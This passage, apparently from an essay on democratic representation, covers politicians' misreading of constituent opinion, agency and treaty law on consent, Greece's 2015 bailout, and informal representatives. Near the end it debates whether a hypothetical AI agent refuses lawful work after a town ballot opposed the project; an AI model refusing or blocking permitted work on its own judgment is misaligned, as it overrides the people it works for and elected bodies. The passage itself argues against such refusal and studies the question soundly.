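Politicians knew something about their constituents' opinions, since those from more liberal districts gave more liberal estimates. But such estimates can still be wrong about the majority. Suppose 55, 65 and 75 percent of people in three districts oppose closing their hospitals, and their legislators estimate 35, 45 and 55 percent. The estimates correlate perfectly with opinion, yet two of the three legislators are wrong about what the majority wants. The correlation of 0.63 that Miller and Stokes found on civil rights therefore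 shows that members' estimates tended to be higher in more favorable districts, but not that members knew where the majority stood.

The gap on background checks is large enough to suggest a different explanation. In November 2016 Nevada's voters approved a background-check measure by less than one percentage point, and Maine's voters rejected one. Politicians who estimated support at about half may have been thinking of how people vote after a campaign, while the survey recorded what people say before one. If so, the politicians would be better forecasters than they look, but that would not help a delegate who considers polls the best measure of constituents' wishes. This explanation also seems unlikely to account for errors on issues such as same-sex marriage, which Americans had debated for years.

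In *What Politicians Believe about Their Constituents*, a short summary of their research, Broockman and Skovron report asking some candidates the same questions again after the November 2012 election. The candidates' estimates of their constituents' opinions were no more accurate than before, even among those who had spent more time talking to voters.

### The same errors in other countries

For *Inaccurate Politicians*, Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues interviewed 866 national and regional politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland in 2018 and 2019. They asked each politician about eight or nine current proposals and surveyed citizens on the same ones. To avoid ambiguity about what "opinion" means, they asked the politicians what a poll of a representative sample would show.

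In Belgium, Canada and Germany, 488 politicians estimated the opinion of the general public, and they were wrong about which side had the majority 29 percent of the time. Seven in ten of these mistakes concerned proposals on which at least 60 percent of citizens took the same side. About one politician in five did no better than a coin toss. The estimates were off by an average of 17.6 percentage points. Politicians were about as inaccurate about their own party's voters, so listening to their supporters instead of the whole public does not explain the errors.

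Walgrave and colleagues also gave the task to ordinary citizens, who were 20.9 points off on average, only about three points worse than the politicians. The politicians might also have taken the task more seriously, since they did it with an interviewer in the room while citizens answered online. The study's main weakness is its low response rate in some countries, with only 17 percent in Canada and 15 percent in Germany, compared with around 75 percent in Belgium and Switzerland. However, the politicians who responded resembled their colleagues in age, gender and seniority.

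In *Politicians' Reading of Public Opinion and its Biases*, Walgrave, Soontjens and Sevenans cite an April 2020 survey in which 54 percent of Belgian respondents said that politicians and parties were not aware of what citizens want. These respondents may have overrated their own knowledge of what other citizens want.

Pilet et al. (2023) found that the errors in the same four countries had the conservative bias that Broockman and Skovron had found in the United States, which makes a purely American explanation unlikely. Broockman and Skovron had suggested that the bias arises because politicians hear more from conservatives. In 2008, Republicans were 39 percent more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member's office, and they were especially likely to contact fellow Republicans. Later research elsewhere has not supported their explanation.

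### Newer evidence on the size of the errors

The newest work confirms that politicians misread public opinion but suggests that earlier studies overstated their errors. In *Beyond the mean*, Dias, Lucas and Sheffer (2026) argue that a survey question asking for a single number does not match how politicians think, since politicians usually picture their constituents as a collection of groups. The study surveyed municipal politicians in Canada and asked about constituents' positions on a left-right scale, not on particular policies.

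When asked the usual kind of question, 1,865 politicians placed their average constituent too far to the right, by about 0.5 to 0.7 points depending on the method and year. For comparison, Canadian men and women differ in ideology by about 0.5 points. Roughly three in ten politicians put their residents on the wrong side of the midpoint, which is close to the share of majorities misjudged in Walgrave and colleagues' study.

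In a 2024 experiment, 788 politicians estimated residents' opinions both by giving a single number on the scale and by placing twenty tokens along it, each standing for 5 percent of residents. The average error was 0.67 points with the single number and 0.19 with the tokens. Politicians who placed the tokens first gave a more accurate single number, and this accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement. Dias and colleagues infer that the token task made politicians think harder, and that its format also helped.

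Some of the improvement may be mechanical, because spreading tokens along the whole scale pulls the average towards the middle, where many towns' true averages probably are. Politicians who had already done the task also gave better single-number estimates, which suggests that this is not the full explanation, though they may have been trying to match the distribution they had just laid out. Either way, an improvement on a general ideological scale does not show that politicians know what their constituents think about background checks or hospitals.

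The order in which politicians placed the tokens helped explain their errors. They tended to begin with constituents who thought as they did, and later added too many conservatives. These tendencies partly canceled out for politicians on the left but added up for those on the right. In the Niskanen Center interview *Elites Misperceive the Public*, the political scientist Alexander Furnas said that influential people who do not hold elected office also tended to assume that the public agreed with them, but showed less sign of generally overestimating how conservative it was.

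A foreign government, an AI system or anyone else who relies on a representative's account of what constituents want should therefore expect honest mistakes as well as deliberate misrepresentation.

### What happens when legislators get better information

If legislators sometimes vote against their constituents' opinions because they don't know them, accurate information should change those votes. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, tested this during a special session of New Mexico's legislature in the summer of 2008. They surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals, an average of about 150 per state house district. They then gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts.

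Legislators who received the poll results were much more likely to vote in line with their constituents than those who did not. Because the recipients were chosen at random, the two groups are unlikely to have differed in some other important way, which is the experiment's main advantage over comparisons of votes and polls. Butler and Nickerson concluded that legislators want to be more responsive than they usually are, and can be if they have solid information.

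The evidence is strong for that setting but narrow. New Mexico has 112 legislators, so at most 56 received the results, and all the votes concerned one set of spending proposals. Legislators may have been more open to persuasion on these than on abortion or gun control. The experiment also does not show whether the informed legislators felt a duty to follow their districts or feared what would happen if they didn't.

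Legislators talk to one another, so those who received the results may have passed them to colleagues who did not. The comparison would then understate the effect, because some of the uninformed group would have learned the results too. Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalyzed the data and estimated a total effect twice as large as Butler and Nickerson had reported. In 2016 Coppock corrected a coding error, which left too little evidence to conclude that secondhand information had changed anyone's vote. The correction does not weaken Butler and Nickerson's original result.

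*Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (Kalla and Porter, 2021) reports two field experiments that invited 2,346 sitting legislators to look at data on their constituents' opinions. Only 11 percent of those invited opened the data in one experiment and 2.3 percent in the other, according to Poliscidata's *Beyond the Dashboard*. Those who did look were no more accurate about those opinions afterwards.

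This result seems to contradict the one from New Mexico, but the experiments differed. Butler and Nickerson delivered results about proposals that legislators were about to vote on, while Kalla and Porter offered general data that legislators had to look up themselves. So few legislators looked at the data that we can learn little from the second experiment about how accurate information affects legislators who absorb it. It does suggest that many legislators will not make much effort to get such information, at least from academics they don't know. Perhaps they distrusted the source or thought they already knew the answer, since legislators who are wrong about their district usually have no reason to suspect it.

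Calls from constituents, like better information, can change legislators' votes. Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which a few dozen calls did so. A poll of 150 people is a reasonable guide to a district's opinion, but a few dozen callers may all belong to one campaign. A legislator who responds to the calls can therefore end up further from majority opinion than one who ignores them.

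### Why a vote against opinion is hard to interpret

Suppose four legislators from similar districts vote to close their small hospitals, though 60 percent of the people in each district oppose it. The first has studied the survival figures and thinks closure will save lives. The second thinks it will cost lives but votes yes because her party's leaders have threatened to take away her committee seat. The third has taken large donations from the company that will build the new hospital. The fourth believes that most residents support closure because nearly all the letters he gets come from doctors who want it.

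Only the legislator who studied the figures acted as the kind of trustee Burke had in mind. The one who misread his mail was trying to be a delegate and failed. The four votes are identical in the official record, so anyone who counts them all as independent judgment will greatly overestimate how common trustees are.

A vote that matches constituents' opinion is just as ambiguous, because the legislator may agree with the district, obey it, fear it, or follow a party that happens to take the same side. In Matsusaka's data, 66 percent of votes matched the majority's opinion, but most of these came from legislators who leaned the same way ideologically, which is not what defenders of instructions mean by a delegate.

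Other evidence can separate some of these cases. Miller and Stokes interviewed members confidentially about their own views and asked how well their votes had expressed them. On foreign policy, the correlation between views and votes was 0.75 among members who said their votes expressed their views fairly well, and 0.04 among those who said their votes did not. So at least some members knew they were voting against their own judgment. Experiments can also identify mistakes. If a legislator votes differently after being told what the district thinks, then ignorance was part of the reason she would have voted the other way.

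Legislators' votes can also reflect constituents' circumstances and donors' money. Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2008) studied two American laws from the 2008 financial crisis. Members of Congress were more likely to support help for homeowners if mortgage defaults had risen in their districts, and they responded especially to defaults among voters of their own party. Members who received more money from the financial industry were more likely to support the bank rescue. Defaults measure what constituents needed, not necessarily what they wanted, so the link between defaults and votes is evidence that members attended to constituents' interests. The link between donations and votes is harder to interpret, since donors may give to politicians who already agree with them.

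Even with good data, the causes of a vote can be impossible to separate. A legislator who favors a policy is likely to assume that her district does too, so her own judgment can lead her to misjudge its opinion. A loyal party member may have joined because he shared the party's views, or may have come to share them after joining.

### What the findings can and cannot settle

These findings don't settle whether a representative should be a trustee or a delegate. Burke could still say that legislators who always voted with public opinion in their districts were betraying their constituents, and John Page could still say that legislators who never did were misusing power that belonged to the people. Legislators also don't always deserve credit for matching their constituents' opinions. In 1958, members came closest to acting as delegates on civil rights, an issue on which many southern members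 voted against protecting Black constituents whom their states kept from voting.

Both sides also rely on factual claims. Burke assumed that members learn things in Parliament that voters do not know. According to *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* (2025), legislators largely resemble the public in knowledge and learning and do not reason better, but they seem to hold accurate beliefs about a policy by the time they vote on it. The paper attributes this to legislative institutions and procedures. This supports Burke's argument that members should listen to the debate before deciding, but it counts against his belief in a natural aristocracy, since it suggests that most voters would do about as well with the same hearings, staff and briefings.

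Voters' ignorance only partly supports Burke's view. Miller and Stokes found that most Americans knew very little about legislation, which is a reason to leave decisions to members. But Burke also relied on voters to judge a member's conduct, and voters who have heard nothing about either candidate cannot do that.

Defenders of the delegate model assume that a district has wishes and that its representative can learn them. Studies of misperception suggest that representatives often fail to learn them by ordinary means such as letters, meetings and campaigns. This is a practical argument for polls, local ballots and formal instructions, and against looser mandate theories that let representatives act on their own guess about what constituents would want.

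Such mistakes also affect the earlier worked example, in which a district did better with a trustee only if it was more than 62.5 percent sure that she shared its aims. That threshold assumed that the majority was right 60 percent of the time and that a delegate always knew what it wanted. If the delegate instead misreads the majority 29 percent of the time, like the politicians Walgrave and colleagues studied, and these mistakes are unrelated to whether the majority is right, the delegate serves the district 0.71 × 0.6 + 0.29 × 0.4, or about 54 percent of the time. The threshold then falls to about 55 percent. The 29 percent figure comes from estimates of national or regional opinion, and a legislator may know a small district better.

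If legislators misjudge their constituents' opinions, that helps the case for trustees only while delegates remain badly informed. A trustee who misjudges those opinions may be weighing the wrong evidence about her constituents' interest, since their opinions are part of that evidence. She also cannot give the explanation that Pitkin thought she owed for departing from their wishes, because she does not know that she has departed from them.

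## When an outsider may rely on a representative's consent

A representative who votes against her constituents' wishes, deliberately or because she has misread them, has to answer to her constituents. People outside the district need to know whether they can treat her agreement as the district's. Elbridge Gerry accepted in 1789 that a vote against instructions would still count, but a company or foreign government that knows about the instructions still has to decide whether to rely on the vote.

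### No authority, or authority used against people's wishes

Suppose a public board owns a district's hospitals, and a developer wants to buy one of the sites. The board's rules require a majority vote for any sale. If the chair signs the contract without a vote, she does so without authority. If the board votes to sell after residents have rejected the sale in a local ballot, it has the authority but is acting against the wishes of the people it represents.

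If the chair acted alone, the developer has to explain why a contract the board never approved should bind the board. If the board voted for the contract, it consented, and the residents have to explain why the developer should not benefit from that consent.

Constituents' expressed wishes can also take away a representative's authority. If a statute allows a sale only after residents approve it in a ballot, a board that loses the ballot has no authority to sell. Delegate and trustee theorists disagree about whether a clear instruction with no legal force also removes authority. Outsiders can't wait for this dispute to end, but two bodies of law give them rules to follow.

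### Apparent authority

Agency law covers people who act for others in everyday business, such as brokers and purchasing managers. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the main American rules. It summarizes case law and is not legislation, but courts often follow it. It uses the term "principal" for the person an agent acts for.

An agent's actual authority depends on her own reasonable belief, and her apparent authority depends on an outsider's, as Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025), a teaching text, explains. The agent must believe, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants her to act as she does. The outsider must believe that she is authorized and be able to trace that belief to something the principal said or did.

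Suppose Ana tells a buyer that her brother Luis is handling the sale of her car, and privately tells Luis to accept no less than $10,000. Luis agrees to $9,000. He has no actual authority to do this because he knows Ana doesn't want it. But Ana had told the buyer that Luis was in charge, and the buyer had no reason to suspect a minimum, so Luis has apparent authority and the sale binds Ana. She can claim against Luis, who had a duty to follow her lawful instructions.

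If Ana had told the buyer about the minimum, he could not reasonably have believed that Luis was free to go below it, so he could not hold her to the sale. He also could not do so if Ana had never mentioned Luis and he had relied on Luis's word alone. The Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model instruction for American juries, says that this kind of authority "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent".

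In the New Jersey case *Justin Gayles et al. vs. Sky Zone*, a child fractured his leg at a trampoline business, which tried to enforce a waiver that someone else had signed on the parent's behalf. The business argued that it reasonably believed the signer had authority. An appeals court refused to accept this as a matter of law on the evidence it had.

The rule is fair because Ana gave the buyer the impression that Luis was in charge, and she could have corrected it with one message. The buyer had no way of knowing what she had told Luis in private. Once the buyer knows about the minimum, he can avoid the problem by calling Ana.

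An agent's authority can also end without a formal dismissal. Under the Restatement, actual authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the agent acting for them. Apparent authority can continue after that, until the outsider can no longer reasonably believe that the agent is authorized.

If a board were simply the residents' agent, these rules would settle whether the hospital sale bound the residents. A board that had lost the ballot would know that residents opposed the sale, so it would have no actual authority to sell. A developer who had read the result in the newspaper could not claim that the board appeared to have that authority. Under agency law, as under a strict delegate theory, an agent who knows that the principal opposes an act has no authority to do it.

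But elected representatives differ from agents of this kind, because an agent must obey the principal's lawful instructions, which can change at any time, while many constitutions forbid voters to bind their legislators. A developer who knows that voters rejected a sale in an advisory ballot can still reasonably believe that the board has the power to sell, because it does. A narrower principle still applies, that outsiders who know about a real limit on a representative's authority cannot rely on appearances to get around it.

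### When a state can disown its representative

Governments deal with each other through presidents, ministers and ambassadors, whose legal powers vary from country to country. Articles 46 and 47 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) set out when a state can disown a treaty because its representative exceeded those powers.

Under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot escape a treaty by showing that its representative broke the state's law on who may conclude treaties, unless the breach was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. A breach is manifest if it would be "objectively evident" to any state acting in good faith and following normal practice.

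Nigeria relied on this exception in *Cameroon v. Nigeria* (International Court of Justice, 2002). In June 1975 the two countries' heads of state had signed a declaration at Maroua, in Cameroon, that extended their sea boundary. Nigeria argued that the declaration was invalid because the Supreme Military Council had never approved it, as Nigeria's constitution required. It said that a neighboring state should have known about such an important limit on the head of state's power. It also cited a letter, sent nine months before the signing, in which its head of state wrote that a joint commission's recommendations needed the agreement of both governments.

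The Court agreed that rules on who can sign treaties are fundamental, but it held that a limit on a head of state's power is not manifest unless the state has at least publicized it properly. States have no general duty to keep up with each other's constitutional changes. The letter was not a specific warning, since it concerned a different meeting and expressed the belief that the two leaders could reach a decision together. In July 1975 the two governments had corrected an error in the declaration, which implied that both thought it valid. The declaration therefore bound Nigeria.

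Nigeria had also argued that a head of state's position as the country's representative is separate from the extent of his powers. This is close to Hobbes's point about the limits of a commission. The Court rejected the argument because the convention treats heads of state as representing their countries in all acts related to concluding a treaty.

This result is harsh for Nigeria, since Cameroon had negotiated with its military government for years and could easily have asked who had to approve the deal. But countries rely on boundaries for generations, and they could put little trust in a signed agreement if a new government could undo it by finding a procedure that its predecessor had skipped. The decision therefore gives a foreign government more protection than Ana's buyer has, since he would lose if he had good reason to doubt Luis's authority.

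Article 47 covers restrictions on a representative's authority to agree to a particular treaty. A government might tell its ambassador to sign only if the text protects its fishing grounds. If she signs without that protection, the government can object only if it told the other negotiating states about the restriction before she signed. In agency law, a buyer who learns of a limit on an agent's authority, even by accident, can no longer rely on the agent's apparent authority. Article 47 requires the government itself to give notice, so a leaked memo would probably not be enough.

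Neither article mentions the population's wishes. Mass protests against a treaty do not affect its validity, even if other governments know about them. A popular vote matters if domestic law makes it a condition of consent. If a constitution required a referendum on a treaty and the president signed after voters had rejected it, the breach would probably count as manifest, because both the rule and the result would be public.

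Outsiders also cannot rely on consent that they obtained by corrupting the representative. Under the United Nations commentary on the draft convention, a state may disown a treaty if another negotiating state directly or indirectly corrupted its representative. A small courtesy does not count as corruption. Consent obtained by threatening the representative personally, for instance with exposure of a private indiscretion, has no legal effect at all.

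### Greece in July 2015

By 2015 Greece had received two international bailouts, which came with deep spending cuts. Syriza, a left-wing party led by Alexis Tsipras, won the January election by promising to end them. When talks with the creditors broke down in June, Tsipras called a referendum on the terms they had proposed on June 25 and urged people to vote no. The existing bailout program expired on June 30, with the banks closed and cash withdrawals limited to 60 euros a day. On July 5, 61 percent voted no.

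Eight days later, after a night of talks with eurozone leaders, Tsipras agreed to the outline of a third program. It included pension savings, higher sales taxes and a large privatization fund, and was in several respects harsher than what voters had rejected. The leaders insisted that the Greek parliament pass the first measures by July 15, before formal negotiations on the loan could begin. Parliament passed them with 229 of 300 votes, although more than thirty Syriza members voted against them. In August it approved the full program, worth up to 86 billion euros. Tsipras then resigned and called an election for September 20. Syriza came first with 35 percent of the vote and formed a government with the same small coalition partner.

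On one reading, Tsipras consented against a plain instruction. His government had called the referendum and campaigned for the result it got. Greek law makes such a referendum binding if at least 40 percent of registered voters take part, and about 62 percent did. The vote had taken place just over a week earlier, the new terms came from largely the same creditors and required similar sacrifices, and every leader in the negotiations knew the result. A buyer who knew this much could not claim to be unaware that the owner objected.

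On the other reading, the government made a lawful judgment about changed terms. Greeks had voted on a specific proposal that had already lapsed, not on whether to refuse every program or leave the euro, and polls showed that most wanted to stay in. Tsipras said on the night of the vote that he had a mandate to negotiate a better deal, not to break with Europe. The new program also offered three years of funding instead of a few months, and the creditors agreed to consider easier debt repayments. Agency law leaves some room for this kind of judgment. A rule quoted in Open Casebook's *Agency Law* lets an agent do what is necessary to achieve the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them.

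The case that Greece gave valid consent is strong. The binding referendum barred the government from accepting a particular plan, which it did not accept, and members of parliament, who were free to vote by conscience, approved the new plan by a wide margin. But it is hard to believe that people who rejected one set of cuts were happy to accept a longer list a week later, so the government also seems to have gone against their wishes. An outsider can accept both conclusions, because a representative can misuse authority they really have.

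The September election seems to support the government's case. Voters knew the terms by then, and those who objected had a clear alternative in the party formed by Syriza's rebels, which won just under 3 percent and no seats. This resembles ratification, in which a principal approves an unauthorized act afterward. But the program was already in force by September, and abandoning it would have been costly, so the result does not show whether voters would have approved the deal in July. The election also came too late for the creditors to rely on when they accepted the deal.

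The creditors had also put Greece under economic pressure. The European Central Bank had capped emergency funding for Greek banks in late June, and the banks could not reopen normally without a deal. When the convention's drafters discussed coercion, some wanted to include economic pressure, such as "a threat to strangle the economy of a country", but the drafting commission limited the rule to the threat or use of force. The convention covers treaties between states, and Greece's loan came from a European bailout fund, but the same limit suggests that economic pressure would not have invalidated Greece's consent. The pressure does weaken any claim by the creditors that the agreement showed what Greeks wanted.

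### Representatives nobody elected

A developer can look up an elected board's powers, but protest leaders and community spokespeople often have no written powers. In *Speaking for Others* (2024), the philosopher Wendy Salkin calls them informal political representatives. In her account, someone becomes one when and because an audience treats them as speaking or acting for a group. This can happen without the group's approval or even the person's knowledge, so Salkin holds that audiences have duties too.

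Salkin later summarized the book's test for audiences in a talk. You may treat someone as speaking for a group only if you have concluded that it is reasonable to believe that they know enough to speak for it, that they are willing, and that the group has authorized them or would authorize them. There may also be a presumption against treating this person as a representative, for example because people from dominant groups tend to assume that any member of a minority can speak for all of it. In that case you need good enough reasons to overcome the presumption.

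The test developed from Salkin's *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives* (2021), which offered willingness, the group's support and the presumption as considerations to weigh rather than strict conditions. In one of its examples, a seminar in the United States turns to growing up Black in America, and the white students all look to Ambor, a classmate who grew up in Jamaica. They know where she grew up, so they have no reason to think she knows what that is like. Even if she were president of the university's Black Student Association, her election would show that its voting members had chosen her, but other Black students might not have.

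The same article describes a false settlement during the Montgomery bus boycott. On January 21, 1956, the city's mayor met three little-known Black ministers from outside the organization running the boycott. He then announced a settlement that reserved ten front seats for white passengers and ten rear seats for Black passengers. The local newspaper wrongly reported that the ministers had agreed to it. The mayor had been negotiating with Martin Luther King Jr. since December and knew that the boycotters regarded King as their spokesman, so Salkin concludes that he was only pretending to see the ministers as representatives. Even if the ministers had agreed, the mayor would have had no reason to think their consent bound anyone else.

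Salkin holds that informal representatives cannot make concessions for a group without the group's authorization. In 1895 Booker T. Washington told an Atlanta audience that campaigning for social equality was folly, and he pledged Black southerners' patient help to their white neighbors. Nobody had elected him to say this. White listeners may have learned something about Black opinion, but on Salkin's account they could hold Black Americans to the pledge only if Black Americans had authorized it.

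Salkin admits that the conditions are difficult to meet. A city council that required all of them before listening to anyone would hear little from groups without elected representatives, such as undocumented immigrants, who may depend most on informal ones. The best answer seems to be that a council can listen to someone without treating their words as the group's own. It can hear a tenant's complaints about a building without checking whether the other tenants support her. But if she offers to accept a rent increase for all of them, the council should check that they agree.

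When people have not elected someone who claims to represent them, their expressed wishes can be evidence of whether that person speaks for them at all. In 2015 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented himself as the emissary of the entire Jewish people and opposed a nuclear agreement with Iran. A critic quoted by Salkin replied that 52 percent of American Jews supported President Obama's diplomacy. Because American Jews had not elected Netanyahu's government, the poll was evidence that he did not speak for them on Iran at all. A similar poll in Israel, where voters had chosen the government, would have suggested only that he was going against their wishes.

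### What makes an expressed wish count

An outsider who learns that the represented oppose a deal should first ask whether their opposition legally binds the representative. If residents' approval is a legal condition of the hospital sale, the developer should check the ballot result before paying anything. A protest does not legally bind a representative. Residents chanted in Hermantown's council chamber in protest at Google's data center, but the council kept its power to approve the project, so Google can rely on the approval unless a court overturns it.

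Older wishes are also weaker evidence, because people change their minds and circumstances change. A vote from ten years ago against selling the hospital is weak evidence of what people there want now if half the residents have since moved away. Newer statements generally replace older ones. In the Nigerian case, the head of state had called a boundary line drawn in 1971 unacceptable, but the 1975 declaration took that line as its starting point, and the Court held Nigeria to both the line and the declaration.

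It is harder to decide whether a wish covers the deal now on offer. A reasonable test is whether the new terms resolve people's objections to the old ones, because if any change were enough to cancel a vote, a representative could escape every instruction by altering a detail. Suppose residents voted against selling a hospital to a hotel chain because of the long drive to the next emergency unit. They may have no objection to selling it to a charity that would keep the unit open, but a higher price from the hotel chain would not resolve their objection. Greece is a mixed case by this test, since the new program did more about funding and debt but did not remove the cuts.

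Finally, the outsider has to know about the wish or have good reason to suspect it. The Court's decision suggests that governments need not look for each other's constitutional limits, but a developer can usually learn of a local ballot from the news. Asking the board what residents think is less reliable, because politicians often misjudge which side has the majority.

If residents have just rejected this sale in a well-publicized ballot that has no legal force, and the board sells anyway, the developer can enforce the contract but cannot claim it thought residents agreed. The developer should probably ask the board to explain its decision publicly and to give residents time to respond before the sale becomes final. It has more reason to wait if it plans to demolish the building than if it is taking a two-year lease.

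A trustee theorist could object that outsiders should not supervise how a board treats its voters, who can remove its members at the next election. This is a good reason for the developer not to overrule the board, for example by refusing any sale that polls badly. It is a weaker objection to asking the board to reconsider, because the board still makes the decision.

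## Whether an AI should accept consent that the represented have opposed

Suppose the voters of the invented town of Eastbrook reject a proposed data center by 58 percent to 42 in a ballot. Two months later the town council signs an access agreement that lets the company behind the project cross public land, cut down a small wood and connect to the water main. The council gives no reasons. The company's project manager sends the agreement to an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, and tells it to start work. The agent can book surveyors and a felling crew within minutes. Its files include a newspaper report of the ballot, which doesn't mention whether the result binds the council.

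The AI works for the company, the outsider receiving the council's consent, and represents nobody in Eastbrook. A company that had never heard of the ballot could reasonably rely on the signature, but this AI has the report in its files.

An AI could accept the agreement and start, refuse to start, or treat the agreement as valid but question it before doing anything irreversible. Edmund Burke, John Page and Hanna Pitkin wrote about what representatives owe the people they act for, so using their arguments to decide what an outsider should do extends them to a question they did not consider. Accepting follows most naturally from Burke, refusing from Page and other defenders of instructions, and questioning from Pitkin. OpenAI's published rules for its models also support parts of the questioning approach.

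### Accepting the agreement

Eastbrook's voters elected the council to make decisions for the town, including some they would dislike. Burke thought that representatives learn things in debate that voters don't, and the same may be true here. For example, the company may have offered after the ballot to pay for a new water plant. An AI that has only a contract and a newspaper report is badly placed to second-guess people who sat through the negotiations. Residents who think the council betrayed them can go to court or vote it out.

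The rule the AI follows also has to work for other projects. Suppose voters had rejected a shelter for homeless families and the council had signed anyway. Many people who want the AI to refuse to build the data center would want it to build the shelter. An AI that accepts any lawful signature treats both projects alike and doesn't need an opinion about either.

The main weakness of this answer is that the AI can act before a court or an election can stop it. If the next election is eighteen months away and a judge needs a week to hear an urgent case, a crew booked for Saturday will have felled the wood first. Residents could still punish the councillors, but they would not get the wood back. Burke also gave Bristol his reasons, so his arguments give less support to a council that signs without giving any.

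### Refusing to start

Consent makes it acceptable to do things to people that would otherwise wrong them. If power belongs to the voters, as Page held, the council can pass on only what they have lent it, and Eastbrook's voters had just declined to lend it the power to give this consent. Similarly, a surgeon who has heard a patient refuse an operation cannot rely on a friend's consent instead.

A company with an unpopular project has always needed planners, clerks and site managers to carry it out, and some of them might refuse. If one AI that never refuses does all their work, the town loses this small check on the council and the company.

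This answer has a problem if the roles are reversed. Suppose the voters had approved the data center and the council had refused to sign. If consent comes from the voters, the AI could start work without the council, which hardly anyone would accept. A defender can reply that the project needs the approval of both, so voters can withhold consent but only the council can grant it. This is reasonable, because starting work intrudes on the town and leaving it alone does not. But it implies that the council's office carries some authority that a majority of voters cannot supply.

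The chief objection is that an AI that decides what the people really want becomes a trustee nobody chose. The objection seems unfair in the simplest version of the Eastbrook case, where an AI that follows a clear ballot result acts more like a delegate. But somebody has to decide whether the ballot covers this agreement, whether turnout was high enough, and whether the voters' wishes outweigh the council's lawful decision. If the AI decides these questions and acts on its answers, it overrules an elected body, and the residents can't vote it out.

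OpenAI warns against something similar in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the latest version, which says that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency and risks paternalism. The passage is mostly about the people who give the model instructions, but the danger seems greater when the AI guesses at the wishes of a whole town it has never dealt with.

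An AI model's errors can also affect many towns, while a planner with the same error rate would affect only the few she worked in. Suppose companies ask one model to act on 1,000 local agreements, and voters have clearly rejected 50 of them. If the model recognizes 90 percent of those, it refuses 45. If it also wrongly refuses 10 percent of the other 950, perhaps by mistaking a vote on an earlier plan for a vote on the present one, that adds 95 refusals. About two-thirds of its refusals would then be mistakes, each blocking a project that voters had not clearly rejected.

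### Questioning the agreement first

Pitkin held that a representative who goes against the wishes of the represented owes them an explanation based on their interest, but she did not say that the act is void without one. By analogy, the AI can treat the council's signature as valid and still take the missing explanation as a reason to ask questions before the felling crew arrives.

The AI should first find out whether the ballot binds the council, by reading the local rules or asking the company's lawyer. It should tell the project manager plainly that voters rejected this project two months ago and that the council has given no reasons, and suggest that the company ask for them. Meanwhile it can get quotes, draft permit applications and arrange surveys, all of which the company can abandon later. It should not book the crew. It should not write to the newspaper or lobby the councillors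 either, since nobody has given it that job.

Suppose the manager replies that the ballot was advisory, the council has the power to sign, and work should go ahead. On this approach, the AI should usually proceed, because someone accountable for the decision has made it knowing about the conflict. It should still decline if it has good reason to think the agreement is illegal.

Someone who favors refusing will say that this only delays acceptance. That is partly true, but the delay can matter because the council may explain itself, residents may have time to reach a judge, and the manager can no longer say that nobody mentioned the ballot. The manager also has an interest in the answer, so a sensible company would send such questions to someone outside the project.

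Someone who favors accepting such consent will worry that an AI that questions every contract will be a nuisance, and that managers will learn to approve its warnings without reading them. The AI should therefore raise the matter only when it has definite evidence that the represented opposed this act, and hold back only from steps that are hard to reverse. With these limits and the error rates above, the AI would still be wrong in two-thirds of the cases it raised, but each mistake would usually lead to an extra message and a delay of a day or two rather than the loss of a project.

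### How the answers change with the facts

The answers give different instructions in the original case, but small changes to it can bring them together or move them further apart.

| The facts | Accept | Refuse | Question first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent ballot, legal effect unknown, no reasons given | Start work | Don't start | Hold the felling crew and ask |
| A poll found 58 percent against, and there was no ballot | Start work | Divided, since strict mandate theorists don't treat a poll as an instruction | Mention the poll and ask the council's reasons before felling |
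| The law requires voters' approval, and they refused it | Don't start, because the council had no power to sign | Don't start | Don't start, and tell the manager and the lawyer |
| The ballot took place ten years ago | Start work | Probably start, because the vote is weak evidence of present wishes | Look for anything newer, then start |
| The council held hearings and published its reasons | Start work | Don't start unless voters have changed their minds | Start, if the reasons deal with what voters objected to |

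The legal effect of the vote matters more than the theory of representation. If the law makes voters' approval a condition of consent, even a representative who firmly follows Burke cannot consent without it. An AI that accepts signatures without checking would miss this, so it has to ask some legal questions before accepting, but no others.

It is harder to judge how much weight a poll should have. With 400 respondents, the margin of error is about five points, so 58 percent probably reflects a real majority. But respondents may have thought about the data center for only a minute, while voters in a ballot have usually heard a campaign. The council is also free to consider a poll and decide against it, and its silence doesn't show that it ignored the poll.

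Delegate theorists and Pitkin disagree most clearly about a council that goes against its residents' wishes and explains why. Suppose residents voted no because they feared for their water supply, and the council consented after getting a binding promise that the company would use recycled water. For Pitkin, this is close to what a good representative should do. A delegate theorist will ask why the council did not put the new terms to a second ballot, which is a fair question if there was time for one. The AI could pass that question on, but it would be odd for it to insist on a ballot that the law does not require.

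### Language models as delegates and trustees

An AI that ignored both the ballot and the council and asked what would be good for Eastbrook would have to judge other people's interests well. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested how language models do this. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write biographies of 100 imaginary American voters, including their age, income, religion and party. Four models then voted on each person's behalf on policies covering 15 topics. Experts have no clear consensus on ten of these, such as immigration and the minimum wage, but largely agree on the other five, such as vaccination and fluoride in water.

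In the delegate condition, the model predicted how the person would vote. In the trustee condition, it scored from 0 to 100 how good a yes and a no would be for that person in the short term (*S*) and the long term (*L*). The researchers combined the scores with a weight α between 0 and 1:

*U* = α*S* + (1 − α)*L*

The trustee voted yes if *U* was higher for yes than for no. One voter, Maria, was a Republican manager who cared for her elderly parents. A Claude model from Anthropic scored universal healthcare for her at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and scored going without it at 75 and 50. *U* was therefore 70 − 15α for yes and 50 + 25α for no, so her trustee voted yes whenever α was below 0.5, meaning the long term counted for more than the short term. As her delegate, the model voted no, citing her party and her belief in individual responsibility.

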